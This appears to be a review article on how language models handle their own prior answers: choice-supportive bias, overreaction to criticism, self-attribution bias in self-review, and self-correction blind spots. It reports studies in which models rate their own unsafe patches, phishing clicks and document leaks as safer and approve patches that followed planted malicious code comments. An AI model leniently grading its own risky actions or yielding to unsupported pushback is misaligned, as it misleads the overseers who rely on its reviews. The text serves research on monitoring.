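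A decisive experiment would present the same counter-argument with no author named, as the model's own, as another model's, and as an expert's. Every version should include the same sentence, such as "Note: this reasoning was produced by another model in a separate earlier session", with only the author changed or left out. The model's first answer should stay visible.

If all three labels raised the flip rate over the unlabelled version by the same amount, naming any source would be enough to explain the original result. If the self-label and the expert label raised it equally and the other-model label did not, the most likely explanation would be that models treat their own earlier reasoning as credible. If the self-label raised it more than both of the others, that would suggest that being named as the author has an effect of its own.

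Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged models with arguments that other models had written, but always without a label. Ten-sentence arguments from other models overturned 48.6% of correct answers on average, compared with 50.2% for a model's own. The real author made little difference on average, although the gap reached about ten percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B.

The experiment would need more questions than the clean expert test, which used about 250. That test's uncertainty was roughly two to four points either way for each model, too wide to separate two labels whose effects differ by two points. Nikeghbal and colleagues used 2,052 questions, and their uncertainty was between 0.4 and 1.4 points. They also released their arguments and records, which a follow-up could reuse. For one argument length, each additional label would take at most 6,156 new calls per model, one for each wrong option.

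## Does a model hold on to an answer because it gave it?

*Who Flips?* varied the label on the opposing argument and left the model's first answer unchanged. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied whether the model could see its first answer. Models changed their answers much less often when they could see the first one. In the main model, this effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model. The researchers call the effect a choice-supportive bias, meaning greater confidence in an option because one has already chosen it.

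### Showing and hiding the first answer

The 2025 preprint, a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, focuses on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The model answers two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at (a) 16.8 or (b) 25.3 degrees. It replies with a letter and no reasoning, and gets about three quarters of the questions right. The researchers compute its confidence from the probabilities it gives to the two letters, rescaled so that answers with a confidence of 0.8, for example, are right about 80% of the time.

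They then present the question again in a new prompt, with the model's answer in the assistant's turn and advice in the next user message. The researchers attribute the advice to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, but they invented this adviser and can choose its answer and accuracy. The advice agrees with the model's first answer, opposes it, or is neutral, with the adviser's answer blanked out. In half of the versions, the researchers replace the model's first answer with "xx" and tell the model that they have done so. Three kinds of advice, six levels of accuracy and two ways of displaying the answer make 36 versions, and the researchers tested Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 questions in each.

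Studies of people cannot hide the first answer, because participants remember what they chose, so researchers have to influence confidence in other ways. In the experiment in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, researchers altered what participants saw so that they felt surer without becoming more accurate. Participants whose confidence rose more also changed their minds less (a correlation of −0.69), but all of them still knew their first choice.

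With a language model, researchers can record the answer and confidence, then ask again in a new session as if the model had never answered. The second answer will sometimes differ because the model samples its replies at random and small changes in the prompt can affect them. Researchers measure this variation with the version that hides the first answer and gives neutral advice. In the hidden versions, a "change of mind" means only that the second answer differs from the stored first one, which the model cannot see.

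| Advice | Changes, answer hidden | Changes, answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | near 0% | 0% |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The figure for neutral advice with the answer hidden follows from the average and the other two rates.)

The first row is the clearest evidence of the bias because neither version contains any advice. The model never changed its answer when it could see it, though it sometimes did when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while average confidence barely changed when the answer was hidden. The model could have worked out the same answer again from the question, so seeing it was no good reason to become more confident.

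### Three controls

A model might keep its answer by copying the letter it sees, without considering the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used a task that the model always got right, picking the even number out of two two-digit numbers, and put the wrong answer in the assistant's turn. The model changed this planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it must have processed the question as well as the visible answer. However, the model can hardly be unsure on this task, and copying may play a larger part when it doesn't know a city's latitude.

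The model might also favor the visible answer because it is written in the prompt, while the model has to recall the latitude from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were visible as well as the answer. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials with the answer shown and 33.2% with it hidden. This gap of 16 percentage points is most of the 19.4-point gap in the original experiment. The two effects did not differ significantly in size according to the main text, but the new one was significantly smaller according to a figure caption.

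In the third control, the final user message attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma 3 12B changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In this version, the original answer apparently stayed in the assistant's turn. The supplement prints only the last user message, but that message refers to the original answer "above", and the researchers describe no change to the earlier turns. This matters because moving the answer would have changed its position as well as its stated author. If it did stay in place, a sentence naming another author was enough to cancel the effect of position. The original prompt also called the answer "your original answer", so the main experiment combines implicit and explicit attribution and does not show whether position alone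 would produce the bias. Li and colleagues found that most models cannot identify their own turn from its position, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

But the new message also included a remark that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original had no such remark about the model's own answer. Such a remark can weaken a source's influence by itself, as "but they may be wrong" did in Tang and Lin's experiment. A fairer control would leave out the remark or add it to both versions.

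With that reservation, the result is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence. Another model's answer is new information, whereas the model's own answer repeats what it could work out again. Sensible use of the evidence would therefore mean giving more weight to a visible answer from another model, but Gemma 3 12B gave more weight to its own.

Showing Gemma 3 12B its own answer does not make it change that answer more often, and attributing the answer to another model does not make it change less often. These results are evidence against the claim that models abandon answers because they generated them.

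Having generated the answer does not explain why the model keeps it either, because the model had generated it in both versions of the third control. The model kept the answer when the prompt presented it as the model's own. *Who Flips?* reports higher flip rates when arguments were labelled as the model's own, which is compatible with this result because those arguments opposed the model's answer.

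### What an ideal updater would do

A visible answer makes Gemma 3 12B harder to move, yet it still gives up 39.2% of its visible answers after opposing advice. To judge whether that is too many, Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with the result of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the model chose (b) and the adviser chose (a), the rule is:

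Pr(b is right | adviser chose a) = Pr(adviser chose a | b is right) × Pr(b is right) / Pr(adviser chose a)

Suppose the model's confidence in (b) is 0.8 and the adviser is right 70% of the time. The adviser could have chosen (a) in two ways:

- **(b) is right and the adviser is wrong:** 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- **(a) is right and so is the adviser:** 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

The total probability that the adviser chooses (a) is 0.38, of which 0.24 comes from cases where (b) is right. The model's confidence in (b) should therefore fall to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, which is still high enough that it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees instead, the model's confidence should rise to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90.

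Under this rule, an ideal updater with two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy *a* exceeds its own confidence *c*. The two products are *c*(1 − *a*) and (1 − *c*)*a*, and the first is larger exactly when *c* is larger than *a*.

Gemma 3 12B switched much too readily when its answer was hidden. The researchers looked for the level of confidence above which the model kept its answer more often than not:

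| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The adviser in the first row has 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question, so its opinion should have no effect. The model nevertheless tended to follow it unless the model's confidence in its own answer was above 0.77. The rate of switching dropped steeply around each threshold, so a small difference in confidence could determine whether the model almost always switched or mostly kept its answer.

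When its answer was hidden, the model changed its confidence in response to opposing advice by an average of 2.58 times the ideal update. Its response to agreeing advice was close to ideal, at 1.095 times. These figures are averages of the ratios for individual trials, so trials with a very small ideal update can have a large effect on them.

Bayes' rule in this form also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. The prompt describes the adviser as trained on exactly the same data, which makes shared mistakes plausible. Agreement should then count for less than the formula implies, and the model's response to agreeing advice may be less ideal than it looks. Shared mistakes would not justify following an adviser that the prompt describes as no better than chance.

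### How one model can be stubborn and easily swayed

In the example, confidence should ideally fall from 0.8 to 0.63, a drop of about 0.17. If the average overreaction applied here, the confidence of a model that could not see its answer would drop by 2.58 times that amount, to about 0.37, and the model would switch to (a).

When the answer is visible, the model still overreacts, by a factor of 2.0 once the researchers subtract the boost that comes from seeing the answer. Confidence would fall by about 0.34, but the boost adds back 0.21, so it ends at about 0.67 and the model keeps (b). This calculation is rough because both effects vary with the initial confidence, but it shows how the same model can overreact to criticism and still appear stubborn.

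Holding on to a visible answer can bring a model's confidence closer to the ideal. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was on average 0.30 below the ideal when its answer was hidden, but only 0.086 above it when the answer was shown, because the boost from seeing the answer largely cancelled the underconfidence. After neutral advice, there was no underconfidence to cancel, and the boost left the model overconfident by 0.21.

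Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain this pattern, because a sycophantic model would overreact to agreement and disagreement alike, and seeing its own answer would make no difference. This argument depends on their definition of sycophancy. A model that had learned only to yield to objections, perhaps through training on human preferences, would also react more strongly to opposing advice. The effect of seeing its own answer is harder to explain this way.

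The same combination appears in other models, in different proportions.

| Model | Changes after opposing advice, hidden | Changes after opposing advice, shown | Average gap over all advice (points) | Reaction to opposing advice, hidden (ideal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 | 2.44 |
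| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 | Not measured |

(OpenAI's interface did not expose the probabilities needed to measure o1-preview's confidence. The researchers used harder latitude questions for the two OpenAI models, to keep their accuracy similar to that of Gemma 3 12B.)

GPT-4o is the most extreme case. With neutral advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible. With opposing advice, it changed 83.8% of its visible answers. Only asking it to answer again would therefore make it seem committed to its answers, even though it usually abandoned them when contradicted.

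A fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it (47.2%) than after advice that opposed it (33.7%), so the researchers did not analyse it further.

### Overreaction without an adviser

Models can also update badly when nobody disagrees with them. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models some of a patient's medical measurements and asked whether the patient had diabetes. They then supplied the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely those measurements would be if the patient did or did not have diabetes, which let them calculate the update each model's own estimates implied.

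The models' actual updates typically differed from the calculated ones by about 24 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, estimates made with all the measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than estimates made with only some of them. The gap does not show whether models moved too far or not far enough, so this experiment is better evidence that models update poorly than that they overreact.

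In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose experiments in batches and received the results, while another language model estimated their beliefs from their written reasoning. To test whether the models revised their beliefs too little or too much, the researchers compared how far those beliefs moved with how much uncertainty the results removed. They found no entrenchment in prior beliefs, and their data suggested that the first update overwrote most of what the models had initially believed. The models had hypotheses to revise but no answer to defend against a critic, so the result is only weak evidence about choice-supportive bias. However, it makes a general reluctance to revise beliefs a less likely cause of the effect that Kumaran and colleagues found.

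### Do models defend the answers they are surer of?

A model that kept an answer only because it had given it would defend its guesses as firmly as its well-founded answers. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* introduces the term belief-consistent for a model that avoids one version of this fault. On average, such a model gives up its answers no more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. The definition sets no correct overall rate, so a model that rarely gives up its answers and one that often does can both be belief-consistent.

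Pal and colleagues measured this property, which they call deference-consistency, on questions about code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. After a model answered, the user challenged it without giving an argument, for example by saying the answer was wrong. The researchers sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated how often it kept the answers in each group. Their score is the rank correlation between confidence and the rate of keeping an answer. The score is +1 if that rate rises with every step up in confidence, and −1 if it falls with every step.

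| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 |

All seven averages are positive, so confidence generally matters to some extent. The results for single subjects vary much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.57 on school mathematics and −0.17 on graduate-level science, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 and 0.22 on the same two sets. With only ten groups, a score must exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so many of the moderate values are uncertain.

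The score also doesn't measure how large the differences are. A model that keeps 90% of its least confident answers and 91% of its most confident ones can still score +1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much lower than GPT-4o but distinguished better between its right and wrong answers. It kept 60.7% of its correct answers and 27.2% of its wrong ones, while GPT-4o kept 76.7% and 60.2%.

Part of the problem may come from how Pal and colleagues measured confidence. For the scores in the table, they asked the model whether "the answer you have stated" was true and read the probability of its reply. The model could therefore see its answer, which inflated confidence in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. For the three open-weight models, they also measured confidence without showing the answer, by sampling 100 new answers to each question and counting how many matched the original. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B's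 average rose from 0.04 to 0.59, and its score on factual questions rose from −0.89 to 0.64. The other two models changed less, and Gemma 2 9B's average fell from 0.76 to 0.57. Seeing the answer may explain some of Llama's apparent inconsistency, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

Another difficulty is that a model's stated confidence may reflect its readiness to stand by an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, then saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without a separate reasoning mode in use, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, the stated ratings generally predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Confidence computed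 from the probabilities of the answer options separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated ratings did. A belief-consistency test based on stated confidence could therefore reward a model for being ready to stand by an answer without good evidence that it is right.

### Evidence from newer models

Kumaran's later study covers newer models, including four reasoning models, but does not compare visible answers with hidden ones. Ni's experiment with Qwen3.5-27B comes closer to that comparison, and showing the model its first answer roughly halved the rate of wrong final answers. But the prompt also included the model's reasoning, which could have helped it reject the false argument on its merits, and Ni did not attribute the same answer to another model.

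Zhuang, Cao and colleagues provide broader but less direct support in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. They adapted human tests of choice-supportive bias for 19 models, using up to five scenarios, and found that models may remember or evaluate options in ways that favour their initial choice. The most useful repeat of the original experiment on current models would include the version that names another author, because that control separates a model's tendency to keep its own answer from the influence of any answer it is shown.

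## Does a model judge its own work more leniently?

Developers ask models to grade their own earlier work, for instance when a coding agent reviews a patch it wrote. Khullar and colleagues found that models often rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as their own. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

### Three ways to present the same action

The experiment keeps the action fixed and changes how the model encounters it:

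- **New context:** a user message presents the action, normally without naming an author, and the model rates it. This is the baseline.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the action is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

In the previous-turn version for code, the user asks the model to rate "the above patch" and says nothing about who wrote it. The ratings changed little when baseline prompts asked for an objective or fair judgement, or said that another model had written the patch.

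They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest of which was GPT-5 from August 2025. (The paper lists eleven names, but GPT-4o is missing from its ranking of models.)

Two of the tasks use SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. In the correctness task, a model writes a patch and rates it, and the benchmark's tests show whether the patch works. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. In the risk task, they planted code comments that looked like a maintainer's requests for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instruction. The model then rated the security risk and said whether to approve the patch.

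The other two main tasks involve actions with software tools. One has 200 written computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. In the other, an assistant facing replacement handles a company's email and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. The researchers also used essays, open questions and multiple-choice questions.

### Failing patches gain more than passing ones

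Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well ratings separate good patches from bad ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the two groups perfectly.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a new context (the baseline), but fell to 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the previous turn. This means that out of every 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the ratings put about 1 in the wrong order at baseline, 11 in the same turn and 8 in the previous turn. The baseline is surprisingly high for a model that only reads a patch, so the failing patches in this sample may have been easy to spot.

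The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding two points to every rating would leave it unchanged. The drop means that some failing patches moved up past passing ones, and the researchers found that ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. A uniform rise could still do harm if a developer approves every patch above a fixed score.

Approval decisions changed too. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction when the patch was presented as its own. All these patches came from cases in which the model had already failed to resist the instruction, so the figure applies only to reviews after that failure.

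The email task produced the most extreme individual cases. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite also happened, but five to ten times less often.

### Computer use and the order of the two formats

An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports average rating changes across 65 high-risk computer-use scenarios. Models rated the harmfulness of actions such as clicking a phishing link at 82 out of 100 when judging them in isolation. The average was 20.4 points lower when the action was in a previous turn (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 22.4) and 15.6 points lower when it was in the same turn.

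Khullar and colleagues wrote these actions into the transcript, so the models had not chosen them. Some models either refused to accept that they had done something harmful or substituted a safer action. The researchers left these cases out of the comparison, which could exaggerate the average shift, since a model that rejects the premise would probably still call the action dangerous.

Both versions of the study conclude that the bias is strongest when the model acts and rates in the same turn, but their results do not consistently show this. The AUROC for code fell further when both happened in the same turn, while approvals of unsafe patches and the computer-use ratings shifted more when the model had acted in the previous turn. A developer therefore can't assume that a self-review is safer in a separate turn.

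### Weak and contrary results

The bias appeared in every model, but not in every combination of model and task. The results were weaker and less consistent for questions and essays.

In the multiple-choice tasks, a model rates every option, picks one and then rates them all again. If all the ratings rose equally, the cause could just be the repeated rating, so the researchers checked whether the chosen option's rating rose more than the others. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports how often ratings moved each way.

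| Task | Format | More favourable | Less favourable | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, correctness | Same turn | 34.1% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Multiple choice, correctness | Same turn | 65.0% | 29.9% | 5.1% |
| Multiple choice, ethics | Same turn | 70.4% | 21.9% | 8.3% |
| Multiple choice, ethics | Previous turn | 48.0% | 40.8% | 15.2% |

(The last row adds up to 104%, so at least one of its published figures is wrong.)

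The average rating for open questions rose by 0.97 points out of 10, although half of the ratings did not change. For ethics questions in the previous turn, ratings shifted unfavourably almost as often as favourably.

A rise in confidence after choosing an answer isn't always a bias, because choosing may involve working out which option is right. But models also became highly confident in their answers to 1,000 invented questions that had no correct option, and this explanation doesn't apply there.

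The essay results are hard to interpret because Khullar and colleagues' ranking appears to conflict with their text. They rank ten models by how much more leniently each judged the harmfulness of essays presented as its own. By that ranking, seven of the ten became stricter. Gemma 3 27B had the largest shift, becoming stricter by 2.42 points, while the largest shift toward leniency was 0.74 points, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the text, however, they describe favourable shifts as more common than unfavourable ones. The two accounts would agree if the ranking's signs were reversed, so that negative numbers meant lower harmfulness ratings. Until the researchers clarify this, the essay results are not evidence for or against the bias.

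### The bias usually needs text that the model generated

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches. For each pair of models, they compared how the rater scored a patch shown in a new context and the same patch shown in its own previous turn. The gap was usually largest when the rater had written the patch, and often small or absent when another model had written it.

This comparison shows that the boost depends on both position and real authorship. The format alone can't explain it, because other models' patches appeared in the same format without getting the same boost. Ratings in a new context stayed much the same whoever had written the code, so a general preference for a model's own code can't explain it either.

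It also partly addresses the objection that the request preceding a patch in an assistant turn could make the patch look more reasonable, whoever wrote it. Another model's patch placed in the same turn follows the same request. However, the request could still have a larger effect when the patch is the kind the rater would itself have written in response.

In the paper's best-known illustration, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code, so the two ratings differ both in which model is rating and in whether it wrote the code. The full set of pairs avoids this problem. However, according to an appendix, the raters in the cross-model tests were told that a different model had written the output, which the main text doesn't mention. If the prompts did include that statement, it alone might have removed the boost, as a similar sentence did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment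 with Gemma 3 12B.

Computer use is the main exception. The rater generated none of the actions in those 200 scenarios, but it still gave them lower ratings when they appeared in its own turn. This may be because a click shows little about who chose it, whereas a patch has a style and structure that a model might recognise.

### How a test on fixed examples misses the problem

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to check its own patches. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation is convenient and takes less computation than opening a new one, because the model can reuse what it has already computed. The developer tests this set-up on stored patches written by other models, placing each patch in an assistant turn before asking for a rating.

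In the published comparison, a test on stored patches gives an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, so it shows no difference between a review in a new context and a follow-up question. The AUROC is closer to 0.9 when the agent rates patches it has just written. Failing patches also get higher scores in that case, so a cut-off chosen from the stored patches will let through more bad ones than expected.

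The developer can avoid this by testing the monitor on actions that the same model generates during the test. Adding a sentence such as "you wrote this patch" to the stored examples would probably not be enough.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of code. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, but not consistently. They suggest it weakened because longer reasoning made the exchange more off-policy. The published test of reasoning budgets covers one model and one task.

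### Reviewing the work in a new session

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action into a new context, which removes the implicit attribution. However, a reviewer in a new session may not find more mistakes. Song (2026) tested whether it does in *Cross-Context Review*, using 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each item and had the same model review them.

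The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its complaints that match a planted error. One review in the original session scored 27.1% and one in a new session scored 28.6%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly below the new session's review.

Song (2026) points out in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that the new session removed the conversation and also hid the original request from the reviewer. When a reviewer in a new session could see the request, the score was 23.8%, lower than for a single review in the original session, so removing the conversation did not clearly help.

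These results don't contradict the rating experiments. Song planted the errors in text that the model had otherwise written, and the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found is usually weaker for text the model didn't write. Finding errors is also a different task from giving a score. The evidence is weak in any case, because neither preprint has been peer-reviewed and Song excluded one run whose findings couldn't be confirmed as unedited model output. With that run included, the new session's advantage would have been statistically significant (p = 0.043).

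A model from another developer did not do significantly better as a reviewer than Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session, but it found some different errors. Together, one review by each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in new sessions.

### Stating who wrote the text

To test explicit attribution, Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in a user turn. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A given model's average risk ratings under these prompts were typically within 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings were well below that range when the model had generated the patch and the patch was in the model's own turn.

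This seems hard to reconcile with *Who Flips?*, where adding one sentence of attribution raised the flip rate. However, that sentence was attached to an argument against the model's answer, and the models were not giving scores.

Written labels did change scores in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where ten models chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then scored the selections. On a seven-point scale, the models scored selections labeled as their own an average of 0.43 points higher than selections labeled as another's. Compared with no label, six of the ten models raised their scores for the self-label and lowered them for the other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for the self-label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the other-label.

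The disagreement with Khullar and colleagues is smaller than it looks. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and a shift of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Effects of similar size can be described as "significantly shifts" in a study with thousands of ratings and "hardly moves" in a study that compares them with a much larger effect. The creative task also has no correct answer, so a label has more room to affect its ratings than to affect ratings of a patch's security.

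When the same researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

When the label was less direct, models did not consistently favour work under their own name. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents that Popov had written, and named the supposed author only in the filename. The Gemini model scored documents 0.05 points higher out of 10 under its own name than under a rival's, while the other two scored them slightly lower under their own.

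Scores for single documents changed much more than these averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated one text 0.75 points higher when the filename contained Claude's name instead of a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower. There were only four documents, so a different selection could have produced a different average. In a second experiment with 90 model-written texts, each judge gave its own family's texts a slightly higher score under the right name than under a rival's. The advantage was 0.16 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.02 for the others, and it was not significant for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A filename may also be too weak a cue, because a model has to connect a product name such as ChatGPT with itself.

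### Leniency towards one text and preference between texts

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng describe as a model scoring its own outputs above others' when human readers consider them equally good. Measuring self-preference means comparing different texts, so a model that rates its own patch 8 and another model's 6 may simply have written the better patch. But if it rates the same patch 6 in a user turn and 8 in its own turn, the quality of the patch can't explain the difference.

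Much of the apparent evidence for self-preference doesn't separate a model's leniency towards its own work from the quality of that work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seven of the ten models gave their own unlabelled selections higher average scores than they gave other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers found effectively no overall advantage after they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time.

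A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't detect the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* therefore compares how often judges choose their own wrong answers with how often they choose another model's wrong answers. Against this baseline, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

Some models still seem to favour their own writing after such corrections. Popov used the general quality of each author's writing and the strictness of each judge to estimate what score each text should get. When no author was named, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points above that estimate and GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's 0.34 points above it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points below it.

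## What happens when a model is asked to correct its own answer?

A model reviewing its own answer can leave an error that it would correct in someone else's text, or it can abandon a correct answer. Experiments have found both failures, in one case in the same model. Most of these experiments test intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no outside help, such as test results or a hint that the answer is wrong.

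### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 open-weight models without reasoning training the same error in two versions. In the external version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer. In the internal version, the user's message contains only the question, and the wrong answer is prefilled in the assistant's turn for the model to continue from. In Tsui's example, the wrong answer is 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrects it when it comes from the user, but ends its turn without comment when it is in the model's own reply.

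The benchmark has three task sets:

- **SCLI5:** 286 trivial questions about sums, letters and the size of numbers, with a wrong answer.
- **GSM8K-SC:** 1,313 school mathematics problems with worked solutions into which GPT-4.1 introduced a mistake.
- **PRM800K-SC:** 448 harder mathematics problems with solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake.

Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot and measures it as a proportion:

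blind-spot rate = 1 − Pr(correct final answer | error in the model's turn) / Pr(correct final answer | error in the user's message)

A blind-spot rate of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn, and 0 means the error's location makes no difference. The rate is also set to 0 if the model never recovers from the external error. On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer in 65.2% of cases when the error came from the user and in 1.9% when it was in the model's turn. Its blind-spot rate is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.97.

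A model can have a high rate even if it is bad at correcting other people's errors. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 0.89 on PRM800K-SC, although it corrected only 18.1% of external errors and 2.0% of internal ones.

| Task set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
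| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

(Share of correct final answers, averaged over the 14 models.)

The average blind-spot rate was 64.5%, but the models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%.

Besides the apparent author, the two versions differ in that one calls for a new reply, while the other lets the model continue a reply that may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of role and position, and limits the claim to conversational role. In both versions, the tested models had not generated the planted errors and were not asked to check for them. The internal version therefore measures how often a model corrects a mistake unprompted while continuing a reply, which is a different skill from reviewing an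 answer on request.

### Adding "Wait"

Tsui also added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, to about 7%. The word gives no information about where the error is or what the right answer is, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. "But" and "However" also reduced the blind spot, though by less.

Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so any tendency to reconsider looks beneficial. The results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

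Models with reasoning training had blind-spot rates near zero. Some rates were slightly negative, meaning that the models recovered more often when the error was in their own turn. Several of these models often begin with a word like "Wait" unprompted, and QwQ-32B opened with "Wait" on 72.5% of the GSM8K-SC problems. Averaged over the three task sets, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of errors in its own turn with its reasoning mode off, 84.3% with it on, and 86.8% with it off and "Wait" appended.

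One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on reasoning traces but still had a rate of 0.49 on the trivial questions. Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data that rarely shows a mistake followed by its correction.

### Follow-up work in 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated the full comparison on the same 14 models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* comes closest. It attributes the gap mainly to the role under which a text appears and treats "Wait" as incidental.

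Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to explain the effect mathematically. Their theory uses the spectral radius ρ, a number that indicates whether a small disturbance in the model's internal state grows or dies out during generation. They say that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" works only if its effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds a threshold:

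κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so almost any word would pass. The threshold therefore rules out almost nothing in exactly the cases where the theory predicts the blind spot. The proof also derives the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold, before asserting this one.

Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% for four language models, the same figure that Tsui found for 14. But the rates they report for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%, so the paper is not a reliable replication of Tsui's result.

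### Errors that models made themselves

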